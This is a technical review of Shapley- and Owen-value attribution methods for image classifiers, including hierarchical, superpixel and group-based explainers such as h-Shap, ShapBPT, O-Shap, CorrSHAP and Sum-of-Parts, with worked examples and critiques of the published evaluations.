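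The image experiment is weaker evidence than the test with known functions. The recognisable parts consisted of neighbouring regions, while the regions in a random group could be far apart, so the measures might only reflect that nearby regions interact more. A comparison with neighbouring regions that don't form a recognisable part would help show whether the measures reflect recognisable parts or just proximity. People also chose the groups in advance, so the experiment does not show that the measures could be used to find good groups among the many possible ones in an image.

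### Should the axioms apply to groups?

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that Shapley's symmetry and dummy axioms are unsuitable for images. They replace these axioms with versions for groups and use the Owen value with their own method of segmenting images.

Their objection to symmetry is that two pixels almost never affect a convolutional network equally, because its response depends on the pixels' positions and neighbours. This is probably true, but the axiom has no effect when no two regions are interchangeable, so the objection is not a reason to drop it. When two regions are interchangeable, like the halves of the face, dropping the axiom lets a bad partition give them different scores.

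Zhou and colleagues object to how the dummy axiom treats a pixel whose neighbours carry the same information. A convolutional filter may respond just as strongly without that pixel, as long as the rest of the pixel's group is visible. They conclude that the axiom gives every pixel in the group a score of about zero, even though the network depends on the group as a whole.

The axiom's condition must hold for every set of other regions, and the example doesn't meet it. Zhou and colleagues check only sets of pixels inside the group, and their explanation covers only the case where the group's other pixels are present. If no pixel in the group ever changed the score, revealing the whole group one pixel at a time would not change it either, so the score would not depend on the group.

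Suppose a filter responds fully when at least three of four pixels are visible, and otherwise not at all. Hiding any one pixel from the complete image changes nothing, so occlusion gives all four pixels zero. But when the pixels are revealed one at a time, the third always raises the score from 0 to 1. Each pixel comes third in a quarter of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. The objection is therefore valid against occlusion but not against the Shapley value.

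The replacement axioms have their own problems. Zhou and colleagues' group symmetry axiom requires equal values for two regions of a group if they make the same difference to every set inside that group. In the partition {A}, {B, D}, {C}, for example, B (half of the face) and D (the background) each have a score of 0 on their own, so the axiom requires equal values, but their Owen values are 0.4 and 0. Owen's original axiom avoids this because it requires equal values only if they make the same difference to all sets of regions, including sets with regions outside the group.

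The group dummy axiom requires every region in a group to receive a value of zero if adding the whole group never changes the score. Suppose a group has two regions, one that always adds 0.2 to the score and one that always subtracts 0.2. The group has no effect, but the regions' Owen values are 0.2 and −0.2. The axiom would forbid these values even though they are informative.

Zhou and colleagues state that the Owen value is the only attribution that satisfies efficiency, linearity and their two group axioms, but these examples show that it satisfies neither group axiom as written. The established uniqueness theorem uses Owen's five axioms, which keep the null-player axiom for individual regions and add symmetry between groups. The Owen value therefore still satisfies the original dummy axiom, giving zero to any single region that never changes the score.

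Their printed formulas for the Shapley and Owen values also appear to contain a mistake. The correct Shapley weight of a set S among n regions is

1 / [n × C(n − 1, |S|)]

where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size without region i. The paper multiplies by this number instead of dividing by it. With A, B and C as the only players, the printed weights would add up to 2 instead of 1, and A would get 0.7 instead of 0.4. The Owen formula has the same error at both levels.

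A better argument for the Owen value, which doesn't require changing the axioms, is that it never uses a mask in which more than one group is partly visible. Ordinary Shapley values use many masks that show fragments of several objects at once, and a network's response to such images may be weak evidence of how it handles normal ones. With the Owen value, most objects in each masked image are either complete or absent, provided the groups follow the borders of objects. Otherwise the masks still cut objects into pieces, and regions with identical roles can get different scores.

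## Dividing an image into groups: grids, superpixels and trees

All of these group scores require someone to choose the groups before knowing where the evidence is. Suppose a network detects green traffic lights in video frames of 1,280 by 960 pixels, and the light in one frame is about 20 pixels wide. A 4 by 4 grid has few enough regions for exact Shapley values, but each region measures 320 by 240 pixels, and the one with the light probably also contains cars and part of a building. A 64 by 64 grid could isolate the light, but a single pass of permutation sampling would take 4,097 runs of the network.

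Superpixels follow the content of the image, but the user still has to choose roughly how many there will be. If the segmentation algorithm merges the light with the sky behind it, as SLIC merged small printed codes with their background in Telnoff and colleagues' study, no later step can separate them.

A tree of groups allows different group sizes in different parts of the image. The root is the whole image, each group divides into smaller groups called its children, and the groups that don't divide further are called leaves. A method can start with a few large groups and divide only those that seem to matter.

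### Searching by quadrants

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, apply this idea in a method called h-Shap. It divides the image into four quadrants and treats them as the only players. Four players have 16 masks, so 16 model runs give their exact Shapley values. h-Shap keeps only the quadrants whose values are above a threshold, such as zero, and divides each of them into four again, with everything outside that quadrant hidden. The search stops at a minimum region size that the user chooses. All remaining pixels get the same score, and the scores add up to 1.

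Six divisions reduce the full video frame to a region 20 pixels wide. If the light lies inside a single quadrant at every step, h-Shap finds it in 6 × 16 = 96 runs.

The general limit on the cost is

runs ≤ 2^g × k × log_g(n)

where n is the number of pixels, g is the number of children per group and k is the number of relevant leaves. Each relevant leaf lies at the end of a path of at most log_g(n) divisions, and each division takes 2^g runs. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so with g = 4 the path has 8 divisions and the limit is 128k runs.

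This is a large saving only if k is small. Dividing the whole image down to single pixels takes 21,845 divisions, or 349,520 runs, and the limit of 128k runs exceeds this once more than about 4% of the pixels are relevant. But the limit is too high for compact objects, because neighbouring pixels share most of their path through the tree. For an object that exactly fills one 64 by 64 square of the tree, which has 4,096 relevant pixels, the limit is 524,288 runs, but h-Shap needs at most 21,872.

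Teneggi and colleagues prove that h-Shap gives the exact Shapley values if the score is 1 whenever at least one relevant pixel is visible, and 0 otherwise. This is the OR effect of the two interchangeable dogs, extended to any number of pixels. This assumption fits tasks such as screening blood, where one infected cell makes the whole sample positive. Symmetry gives each of the k relevant pixels a value of 1/k, and the dummy axiom gives the others zero. h-Shap can safely drop a quadrant with a value of zero, because it can't contain any relevant pixels.

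If the search stops at regions of s pixels, the map also gives credit to some irrelevant pixels. Teneggi and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between this map and the exact one, which is 1 for a perfect match, is at least 1/√s. For regions of 4 by 4 pixels, this guarantees a similarity of only 0.25. The worst case occurs when each relevant pixel is the only relevant pixel in its region, which is unlikely for a real object.

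### When the parts mean nothing alone

The dog example violates the assumption. Suppose its four regions are the quadrants of the image. The first 16 runs correctly give 0.4 to each half of the face, 0.2 to the ball and 0 to the background, so h-Shap drops the background. It then divides A, one half of the face, with B, the other half, hidden. A scores nothing on its own, so if its parts score nothing either, h-Shap drops all of A, and then all of B for the same reason. Only the ball still raises the score, by 0.1, so the final map gives it all the credit, although the two halves of the face have 80% of the credit at the first step.

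Teneggi and colleagues found a similar failure in an image of infected blood. The map failed when the search reached patches of 5 by 5 pixels, because the network couldn't recognise a cell from such a small piece. They suggest trying smaller and smaller regions and stopping before this happens. That works if the object fits inside one region of the tree, but a border between quadrants can cut through an object of any size. Photographs often have the main object in the centre, where all four quadrants meet. Teneggi and colleagues propose shifting the borders and averaging the maps, which multiplies the number of runs by the number of shifts.

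The later steps also rely on almost empty images. In the last division of the traffic-light search, every mask hides more than 99.9% of the frame, so missingness bias could easily determine which regions are kept.

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks that roughly fit the assumption.

| What the network looks for | Image size | Accuracy | Images explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cross among other small shapes | 100 by 120 | over 99% | 600 |
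| A malaria parasite at one stage of its growth | 1,200 by 1,600 | over 99% | 112 |
| A green traffic light | 960 by 1,280 | about 95% | 300 |

They compared each map with the known location of the objects using the F1 score, which is high when the map marks most of the right pixels and few others. h-Shap had higher F1 scores than the other Shapley-based methods on all three tasks and was 10 to 100 times faster. Only Grad-CAM was faster than h-Shap, but its maps were less accurate.

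The accuracy comparison favours h-Shap because it counts every pixel scoring above 0.000001 as marked. h-Shap gives exactly zero to everything it drops, while a method that leaves faint noise over the background appears to mark most of the image, even if it ranks the object far above the rest. h-Shap's time saving doesn't depend on this threshold.

### Owen values on a tree

h-Shap takes so few runs because it examines each group in only one setting, with everything else hidden. The Partition Explainer in the SHAP library also works down a tree, but it tests each group with different parts of the rest of the image visible. The SHAP documentation describes its results as Owen values.

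Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write out the formula for a binary tree, in which every group T divides into two children, T₁ and T₂. For a region i in T₁,

Owen(i; Q, T) = ½ Owen(i; Q, T₁) + ½ Owen(i; Q and T₂, T₁)

Here Q is the visible part of the image outside T. The formula averages two cases, one with the sibling group T₂ hidden and one with it visible. The calculation starts with T as the complete image and Q empty, and applies the formula again at each level. When it reaches a group that it doesn't divide, it shares the group's effect equally among the |T| regions inside:

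Owen(i; Q, T) = [v(Q and T) − v(Q)] / |T|

In the dog example, suppose the first cut separates the face, {A, B}, from the ball and the background, {C, D}, and the next cuts split each pair into single regions. A then has four equally weighted settings.

| Already visible | Change when A appears |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| B | 0.6 |
| C, D | 0 |
| B, C, D | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.375 |

B also gets 0.375, the ball gets 0.25 and the background gets 0. The calculation uses 12 of the 16 masks. It leaves out the four that show exactly one region from each pair, such as half of the face with the ball.

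The cost follows from a single division. The calculation already has v(Q) and v(Q and T), so it needs two new runs, one with each child visible. The division creates four smaller problems, because each child appears once with its sibling hidden and once with it visible. Dividing a balanced tree completely down to depth d therefore takes

2 + 8 + 32 + … = 2(4^d − 1) / 3

runs, plus two for the complete image and the fully masked one. A tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, so the cost grows with the square of the number of regions. SHAP's *Exact explainer*, another page of the library's documentation, gives the same comparison for M inputs, with 2^M for Shapley values and M² for Owen values on a balanced tree.

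| Depth | Regions | Runs for Owen values | Masks for ordinary Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 170 | 65,536 |
| 8 | 256 | 43,690 | about 10⁷⁷ |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2.9 billion | a number with 19,729 digits |

At 1,000 runs per second, the last row would take 33 days for one image. It needs far more runs than h-Shap, which uses 128 per relevant pixel, because each cut on the way down to a pixel leaves a sibling region that can be visible or hidden. A pixel at depth 16 therefore has 2¹⁶ combinations of visible and hidden siblings, and h-Shap uses only the one in which all the siblings are hidden.

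### Which group to divide next

In practice, the user sets a budget, and the method divides the tree unevenly. Rashid and colleagues say the method always divides the group whose regions have the highest total score so far, which makes it adaptive. Their pseudo-code instead orders the groups only by their weight in the average, which would divide the tree level by level and ignore the scores.

This rule can fail to split a group in which one region strongly supports the class and another strongly opposes it, because the two effects cancel and the group's total is close to zero. h-Shap can drop such a group for the same reason.

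When the budget runs out, the method splits each undivided group's score equally among its pixels. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, an older guide to the method, recommends this for images because it makes sense to give credit to a connected piece of a picture. These pieces can be large, because a complete division into 16 regions takes 170 runs and one into 32 takes 682. A user with 500 runs therefore can't divide the whole image into 32 equal parts, and can get finer detail only in a few branches.

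The position of the cuts therefore matters a great deal. The Partition Explainer's usual tree for images cuts each rectangle in half across its longer side, whatever the picture shows. If the ball C is below A and the background D is below B, a vertical first cut splits the face, and its halves get 0.375 and 0.45. With a horizontal first cut, they get 0.375 each.

### Trees that follow the image

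ShapBPT keeps the recursive formula and the budget but builds a different tree. It uses the binary partition tree, which engineers originally developed to describe images at several scales. The construction starts with every pixel as its own group and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring groups with the smallest distance:

distance = (squared colour range) × area × √perimeter

All three terms describe the group that the merger would create. The colour range is the difference between the group's highest and lowest values in each colour channel, which ShapBPT squares and sums over the three channels. This term delays mergers across a strong edge. The area term keeps the tree balanced, and the perimeter term favours compact shapes. After n − 1 mergers, the whole image is one group, and ShapBPT works down the tree from that group to explain the image.

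If the first few cuts separate the dog from the lawn, the method reaches the relevant area after few runs of the model. Rashid and colleagues tested the terms on 100 photographs with 100 runs each. They measured the best overlap, across all cut-offs, between the top-ranked pixels and the object's outline. Leaving out colour lowered this overlap by 24%, while leaving out the perimeter lowered it by 4%. They did not test leaving out the area term because the tree would be badly unbalanced.

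They then compared ShapBPT with up to 13 other versions and methods on seven tasks.

| Images | Model | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs with object outlines | ResNet-50 | 574 |
| The same collection | artificial linear model | 574 |
| The same collection | Swin vision transformer | 621 |
| The same collection | ViT-Base vision transformer | 593 |
| Everyday scenes (MS-COCO) | YOLO11s object detector | 274 |
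| Faces (CelebA) | convolutional network for features such as glasses | 400 |
| Hazelnuts with and without defects (MVTec) | anomaly detector | 280 |

ShapBPT, the Partition Explainer and LIME were each tested with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 model runs. Averaged over the tasks, ShapBPT did better than the Partition Explainer on insertion, deletion and two measures of overlap with the outlines, and even with 100 runs it beat most of the other methods. At the same budget, ShapBPT and the Partition Explainer differ in running time mainly because their trees take different amounts of time to build.

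The result for ResNet-50 is less clear. The Partition Explainer did slightly better than ShapBPT on insertion and worse on deletion. ShapBPT's clearest advantage was its overlap with outlines, but Grad-CAM reached a similar overlap on this task, although its maps are blurry. The mixed result on insertion and deletion is more relevant to a user who wants to know what the network relies on.

Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank four maps for each of four photographs by how helpful the maps were. The students knew machine learning but did not know explanation methods in depth.

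| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition Explainer | 6% | 3.24 |

Only ShapBPT's lead over the Partition Explainer is significant at the usual 5% level. The p-values for its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME are 0.079 and 0.092. The students said they liked ShapBPT's maps for being crisp and having little noise. A wrong map can have both qualities, and the students had no way to check which map was right. Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary.

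### Merging by the model's own scores

ShapBPT builds its tree from colours and shapes without using the model. O-Shap, which Zhou and colleagues propose alongside their group axioms, uses the model as well as these features. If the model recognises a class in a small segment of O-Shap's tree, it should also recognise that class in every larger segment that contains it. Zhou and colleagues point out that rectangles don't guarantee this consistency. The model might recognise a dog in a rectangle around its face, but not in a larger rectangle that adds a cluttered background.

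O-Shap runs the Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness, and treats each area enclosed by edges as a segment. It then runs the model on each segment alone, with the rest of the image set to the mean value, and merges neighbouring segments with similar scores. Repeated merging produces a tree, typically with four or five levels.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the tree meets their condition, but the proof assumes that a merged segment scores the average of its parts. This excludes joint effects, such as the two halves of the dog's face scoring more together than apart. It also excludes cases where a network recognises a class in each of two segments but not in the two together. The printed merging rule minimises the sum of the score differences between merged segments. Merging nothing gives a sum of zero, so the algorithm must use some additional rule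 to build the tree.

The scores segments get when shown alone are also a poor guide to which segments belong together. Suppose we keep the layout of the dog example but change the scores so that A gets 0.3 on its own, perhaps because it contains an eye, while B still gets 0. B then has the same score as the background below it, so the rule merges those two first. It adds the ball next, because the ball's score differs by only 0.1, and the tree's first cut therefore separates the two halves of the face.

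Zhou and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with 50 features. Ordinary Shapley values require 2⁵⁰ masks, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. They divide the features into two groups, each containing five smaller groups of five features, and calculate that this requires 2^(2+5+5) = 4,096 evaluations. The exponent adds the two groups, five smaller groups and five features along one branch. The Owen values of all 50 features need 9,724 different masks in total, which is still about 100 billion times fewer than 2⁵⁰.

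The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. The two middle columns measure agreement with a person's outline and with a box around the object, and higher is better in both.

| Method | Overlap with the outline | Agreement with the box | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-Shap | 0.338 | 0.471 | 2.52 |
| SHAP | 0.278 | 0.615 | 3.65 |
| h-Shap | 0.225 | 0.494 | 0.48 |
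| Occlusion | 0.179 | 0.402 | 88.14 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.373 | 5.80 |

O-Shap had the best overlap with the outline but came third on the box measure. h-Shap was the fastest of the five, but its overlap was much lower than O-Shap's, plausibly because the photographs show large objects that a network can't recognise from a small piece.

The running times also suggest that O-Shap doesn't score single pixels, although its algorithm is written to do so. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the computation grows between the square and the cube of the number of features. For 50,176 pixels, the square is already 2.5 billion, which is more ResNet-50 runs than the reported times allow. The method probably stops at segments and gives all the pixels in a segment the same score.

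These results don't establish that the new segmentation caused the gain. Zhou and colleagues also combined the Owen value with rectangles and with SLIC superpixels, but they compare those versions with O-Shap only through example heatmaps. They list AOPC, which tracks the model's output as features change, among their measures but leave it out of the results table, so the measured advantage is mainly in plausibility.

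### Grouping by resemblance

CorrSHAP, described in *Towards Explainable Image Classification* (Hasić, 2025), uses similarity between superpixels to decide which ones to test together. It converts each superpixel into a list of numbers, subtracts the mean, and measures the correlation between every pair. To score a superpixel, it tests all combinations of the superpixels that correlate with it, positively or negatively, more strongly than a threshold. L-Shapley also reduces the number of model runs by testing only a superpixel's neighbours, but it selects them by position instead of appearance.

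The table compares the fastest of three versions of CorrSHAP with Shapley values that Hasić estimated by random sampling. Both methods used SLIC superpixels, and the insertion and deletion areas are percentages.

| Network | Insertion, CorrSHAP | Insertion, sampling | Deletion, CorrSHAP | Deletion, sampling | Seconds, CorrSHAP | Seconds, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 0.74 | 15.0 |
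| ResNet-18 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 0.66 | 13.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 22.4 | 23.8 | 0.78 | 36.5 |
| Vision transformer | 76.4 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 0.73 | 18.0 |

*Superpixel Correlation for Explainable Image Classification*, the main paper on CorrSHAP, concludes that the method is more faithful than sampling and 55 times faster. Hasić tested several networks with two segmentation algorithms, eight combinations in all, and the speed-up ranged from 18 to 55 times. The claim about faithfulness is too strong. CorrSHAP did better than sampling on insertion in three of the eight combinations and on deletion in four, usually by small margins, so it is fairer to say that it matched sampling's faithfulness in much less time.

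This success is a little surprising, because superpixels that look alike don't necessarily have a joint effect. Two patches of sky can be almost identical and irrelevant to the score. An eye and a nose look different, but the score may depend on both. If the correlation between the eye and the nose is below the threshold, CorrSHAP never tests them together. The insertion and deletion tests would miss the resulting errors if they didn't change the ranking.

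### Visible edges and the model's evidence

Much of the evidence for these trees is agreement with object outlines. But if a tree merges similar colours, its branches will usually follow such outlines whichever model it explains. Suppose a network recognises dogs only by their ears. If ShapBPT separates the dog from the lawn but exhausts its budget before dividing the dog further, the map shows a sharply outlined dog with the same score everywhere. The outline comes from the photograph, and the model determines only the total score inside it.

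Rashid and colleagues try to avoid this problem with an artificial linear model whose score is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. We know that this model uses exactly the outlined area, and they call the test fully unbiased. ShapBPT beat the Partition Explainer at every budget from 100 to 1,000 runs. But in this test the evidence stops at the object's outline, which is the situation ShapBPT's tree is designed for. A useful control would replace the outline with an area whose boundary doesn't follow visible edges, such as a randomly placed rectangle. The Partition Explainer's tree might well do better there.

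The claim that ShapBPT speeds up the calculation of Shapley values is based on the same linear model. With budgets from 100 to 2,000 runs, the Partition Explainer needed far more runs than ShapBPT to reach similar results. Owen values equal ordinary Shapley values for linear models, as the SHAP documentation notes, so both trees lead to the same answer and ShapBPT's gets there sooner. For a network with joint effects, different trees can give different Owen values even with an unlimited budget, as the two possible first cuts did in the dog example. On such a network, the faster method may be converging to different values from the slower one.

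One way to reduce the dependence on visible edges is to form superpixels from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each part of the image. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) does this instead of using a separate segmentation algorithm. The method requires access to the network's internals, and strong activation doesn't guarantee a strong effect on the output.

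Another option is a modern segmentation model such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which recognises whole objects and parts better than an algorithm based on colour. Rashid and colleagues explain that they couldn't build their tree directly from SAM's masks because the masks overlap and don't form a hierarchy in which each one lies inside a larger one. The Owen value requires groups that divide the image without overlap at every level, so another algorithm would first have to assign each pixel covered by more than one mask to a single group.

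## Overlapping groups, found by search or built into the model

The Owen value divides every joint effect among regions, giving each region a single score. If each group has its own score instead, and a region may belong to several groups, the scores can match the model's output under every mask.

### Exact scores from three groups

No list of single-region scores can do this in the dog example, because each half of the face scores 0 alone but the two score 0.6 together. The best possible list has a total absolute error of 3.0 over all sixteen masks, or about 0.19 per mask, compared with 4.2 for the Shapley values. Several lists reach 3.0, and one of them gives 0.1 to the ball and nothing to the face, so a small total error doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation.

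A partition into non-overlapping groups isn't enough either. Take the groups {A, B}, {C} and {D}, where each group's score counts only when the whole group is visible. The mask that shows only the face fixes the score of {A, B} at 0.6, and the mask that shows only the ball fixes the score of {C} at 0.1. The complete image then gets 0.7 instead of 1.0. Adding the group {A, B, C}, which overlaps the first two, with a score of 0.3 corrects the total.

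| Visible regions | Complete groups | Sum of their scores | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | none | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | {C} | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A, B, D | {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A, B, C, D | {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {C} | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 | 1.0 |

The same construction works for any table of masked scores if each group's score is its joint effect:

v(T) = v(none) + Σ I(S)

The sum runs over all non-empty sets S inside T. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) calls this result the universal matching property and proves it by counting signs. Each I(S) is an alternating sum of masked scores, so each score v(L) appears once for every set that contains L and lies inside T. If T has m more regions than L, the signs add up to 1 − m + m(m − 1)/2 − …, which equals (1 − 1)^m. This is zero unless m is zero, so every score except v(T) cancels. *Where We Have Arrived in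 Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) traces the result for the complete image to Harsanyi in 1963.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) illustrates the formula with image patches that form a head, a tail and a torso, each of which adds its own joint effect to the output. Such a list would be short and easy to read, but the formula doesn't guarantee a short list. With n regions, a model may require up to 2ⁿ − 1 groups, and at that maximum the explanation is as long as the table of masked scores it was meant to summarise.

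Reconstructing even a very simple model's output exactly can take every possible group. If an image contains ten interchangeable dogs and any one of them is enough for an output of 1, every non-empty set of dogs has a joint effect of 1 or −1, so all 1,023 sets are needed. A single group would be enough if its score counted as soon as any member was visible. The number of groups needed therefore depends on the rule for when a group's score counts, as well as on the model.

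### What the Sum-of-Parts theorems prove

In *Sum-of-Parts*, You and colleagues' insertion error also applies to groups. For groups with scores α₁, α₂ and so on, the error on a set S of visible regions is

insertion error(S) = |v(S) − v(none) − Σ αᵢ|

where the sum covers the groups that lie entirely inside S.

You et al. derive their lower bound for a function of d features, each present or absent. They divide the features into three equal parts, P, Q and R. The function adds 1 if all of P and Q are present, and another 1 if all of Q and R are present. They write the search for the best single-feature scores as a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a "dual" version whose solutions give guaranteed lower bounds, here on the total error over all 2^d sets of features.

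The claim that this total grows exponentially is a conjecture. You et al. solved the problem for up to 20 features and fitted an exponential curve to the results. The printed curve is 4.778 + e^(1.332 + 0.198d), which gives about 17 for six features. But giving all six features a score of zero achieves a total of 8, so the constant probably has the wrong sign. With a minus sign, the curve gives 7.7.

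The growth is plausible, but the number of sets grows much faster. If all the scores are zero, the total error is the sum of the function's values. There are 2^(d/3) sets that contain all of P and Q, and as many that contain all of Q and R, so the total is 2 × 2^(d/3).

| Features | Sets | Total error with all-zero scores | Average error per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 0.125 |
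| 12 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.008 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 128 | 0.0005 |

The best scores can only do better than this, so the average error shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows.

You and colleagues also study deletion error, the gap between the fall in the output when some features are hidden and the combined scores of every group that loses a member. Their example is a product of features that falls from 1 to 0 when any feature is hidden. The fitted total error over all sets of hidden features grows almost as fast as the number of sets, but the average error per set falls as features are added. It is 0.18 when each of 20 features gets a score of 0.1, and would be about 0.06 with 196 features and equally well-chosen scores.

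The average error can be small even when the error on an important set is large. All-zero scores are right for most sets in the table because the function is zero for most sets, but they miss the entire output of 2 on the complete image. The theorem still proves that some error is unavoidable, even for a function with only two overlapping joint effects.

Two groups, P with Q and Q with R, are exact for the same function. In the general result by You and colleagues, a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups, and each group's score is the value of the term that uses exactly its features. These scores give zero insertion error and zero deletion error, because hiding some features removes only the terms that involve them.

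The theorem doesn't avoid the problem of 2ⁿ groups. For a fixed image, any table of masked scores can be written as a polynomial in which each region's variable is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The number of nonzero joint effects is m. The theorem gives a short explanation only if the model has few joint effects, and no method for finding them.

### A classifier that adds up groups

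You et al. build a new classifier whose output is a sum over groups. They add two trained modules to an existing network, called the backbone.

1. A group generator takes the complete image and scores its patches with an attention module, which measures how strongly patches relate to each other. Each group consists of the top-scoring 20%, or 39 of 196 patches. The generator produces up to 20 groups, which may overlap and may leave some patches out.
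2. The backbone runs once on each group, with all other patches set to zero. Its weights stay frozen, so each result is an ordinary masked score of the original network.
3. A group selector gives each group a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and many are exactly zero.
4. The new model's output is the sum of the masked scores multiplied by their weights.

In symbols, f(x) = Σ cᵢ v(Gᵢ), where cᵢ is the weight of group Gᵢ. You et al. train both modules with class labels alone, so nobody has to mark good groups by hand. Because choosing the top 20% has no useful gradient, during training they multiply each group's output by the difference between the attention on its selected patches and the attention on the rest.

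This sum averages masked scores, whereas the theorem's sum adds up joint effects, so the theorem's guarantee of zero error doesn't carry over to the classifier. In the dog example, suppose the generator picks {A, B} and {A, B, C} and the selector gives each a weight of one half. The output is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.8, and the groups contribute 0.3 and 0.5. To return 1.0, the model would have to put all its weight on groups that contain both the face and the ball. The 0.6 that the face produces by itself would then disappear from the explanation.

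You et al. call the explanation faithful by construction because the contributions always add up to the output. This property is a version of the efficiency axiom. It doesn't determine what happens when part of the image is hidden, because the generator could then produce different groups and the selector could assign different weights.

### How well the new classifier works

You et al. tested the method on ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with object outlines, using a vision transformer as the backbone. For comparison, they turned existing attribution methods into classifiers by showing the backbone only the 20% of patches that each method ranked highest.

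| Classifier | Error rate | Overlap with the outline | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, complete image | 0.097 | | | |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.630 | 0.930 | 0.109 |
| Top patches by SHAP | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.878 | 0.421 |
| Top patches by LIME | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.859 | 0.476 |
| Top patches by RISE | 0.732 | 0.131 | 0.635 | 0.708 |

Sum-of-Parts had the best result in every column, including against the other methods that You and colleagues tested. You and colleagues modified the insertion and deletion tests, so these figures aren't comparable with those reported elsewhere for other methods. They grow or shrink all of a classifier's groups together, in steps of 10% of the image, and measure the output as a share of that classifier's output on the full input. They also assign the worst possible deletion value whenever the prediction is wrong, which favours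 the more accurate classifiers.

The error fell as the number of groups rose from one to five, then levelled off, so few groups are needed. With two groups, the error was six percentage points higher than with five. Five groups need a quarter of the model runs that 20 groups need, and a user can take in five highlighted areas much more easily than 196 separate numbers.

A more worrying possibility is that the generator, which takes the complete image as input, recognises the object and encodes its class in the shape of the mask. You et al. checked for this by training further networks to predict the label from the masks alone. A convolutional network reached 0.10% accuracy on masks from Sum-of-Parts, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, and 13.4% on masks from FullGrad, a gradient method.

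They conclude that the groups don't leak the label, but another of their probes weakens this conclusion. A simple linear model predicted the class with 2.62% accuracy from the Sum-of-Parts masks, about 26 times the rate of guessing, compared with 0.15% from SHAP masks. This leak is far too small to explain an error rate of 0.267, but it shows that the masks carry some information about the class, and that whether a probe detects it depends on which network is used.

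The small number of model runs also seriously weakens the comparison with other methods. You and colleagues limited SHAP, LIME and RISE to 20 runs per image, the same number as Sum-of-Parts uses. That is about a tenth of one complete pass of permutation sampling over 196 patches, and RISE normally uses thousands of masks. The equal limit is fair for a user who can run the model only 20 times per image, but it leaves out the computation needed to train the two modules. The comparison also doesn't show that groups beat well-estimated single-patch scores.

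You et al. also added three methods that train a network to predict Shapley values, which avoids the limit of 20 runs. FastSHAP had an error rate of 0.827, the explainer for vision transformers by Covert, Kim and Lee 0.732, and the newer AutoGnothi 0.710. Surprisingly, all three did much worse than SHAP with 20 runs. If the quality of the Shapley estimates determined the error rate, we would expect them to do better than SHAP, so something else about how these methods were trained or converted probably matters more.

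The other limit, which would remain even with perfect baselines, is that Sum-of-Parts explains a new classifier that makes almost three times as many mistakes as the original. A user who wants to know why the original network predicted "beagle" gets the masked scores of a few groups, which are real measurements of that network. But the weights, and the claim that these groups together produce the prediction, apply only to the new classifier.

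This matters less when someone can choose which model to use. Cosmologists worked with You and colleagues on maps of the distribution of matter in the universe, from which a network estimates two properties of the early universe. Large empty regions contributed an average of 50.7% to the new model's estimate of matter density, and dense clusters contributed 34.0%. Earlier work also found that empty regions matter most. But the new model's squared error was 0.025, compared with 0.009 for the original, so it may have missed evidence that the original network could use.

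### Adding one patch at a time

A user who has to explain an existing network can instead search for a group with a high masked score. This leaves the network unchanged and does not try to account for the whole output. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) presented an early method of this kind, MoXI, as an alternative to picking the patches with the highest Shapley values.

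The aim is to find the k patches with the highest masked score, for every k. Finding them exactly is too hard for a real image, so MoXI uses a greedy search. It starts with the patch that scores highest alone and then repeatedly adds whichever patch raises the score most. For a set S already chosen and a new patch b, the gain splits into two parts:

v(S with b) − v(S) = [v(b) − v(none)] + [v(S with b) − v(S) − v(b) + v(none)]

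The first bracket is what b adds to an empty image, and the second is b's interaction with the patches already chosen. If b repeats evidence that S already contains, the second bracket is negative and the search favors patches with new evidence. Ranking patches by Shapley value doesn't correct for this repetition.

Sumiyasu and colleagues illustrate the difference with images of four handwritten digits, where the task is to sum the distinct digits. A second copy of a digit adds no information, although by itself it looks as informative as the first. MoXI avoided such copies more often than a ranking by Shapley value did.

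Ranking all n patches takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 runs, which is 19,306 for 196 patches. Finding only the first eight takes 1,540 runs.

Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a small vision transformer classified correctly, and hid patches by dropping their tokens. With only 4% of the patches visible (about eight), the network classified 90% of the photographs correctly using patches chosen by MoXI, 25% using patches chosen by Shapley value, and 2% using patches chosen by Grad-CAM. They estimated the Shapley values from only 200 samples, so part of the gap may be sampling noise. MoXI also searches directly for what this test measures, so we should expect it to do well.

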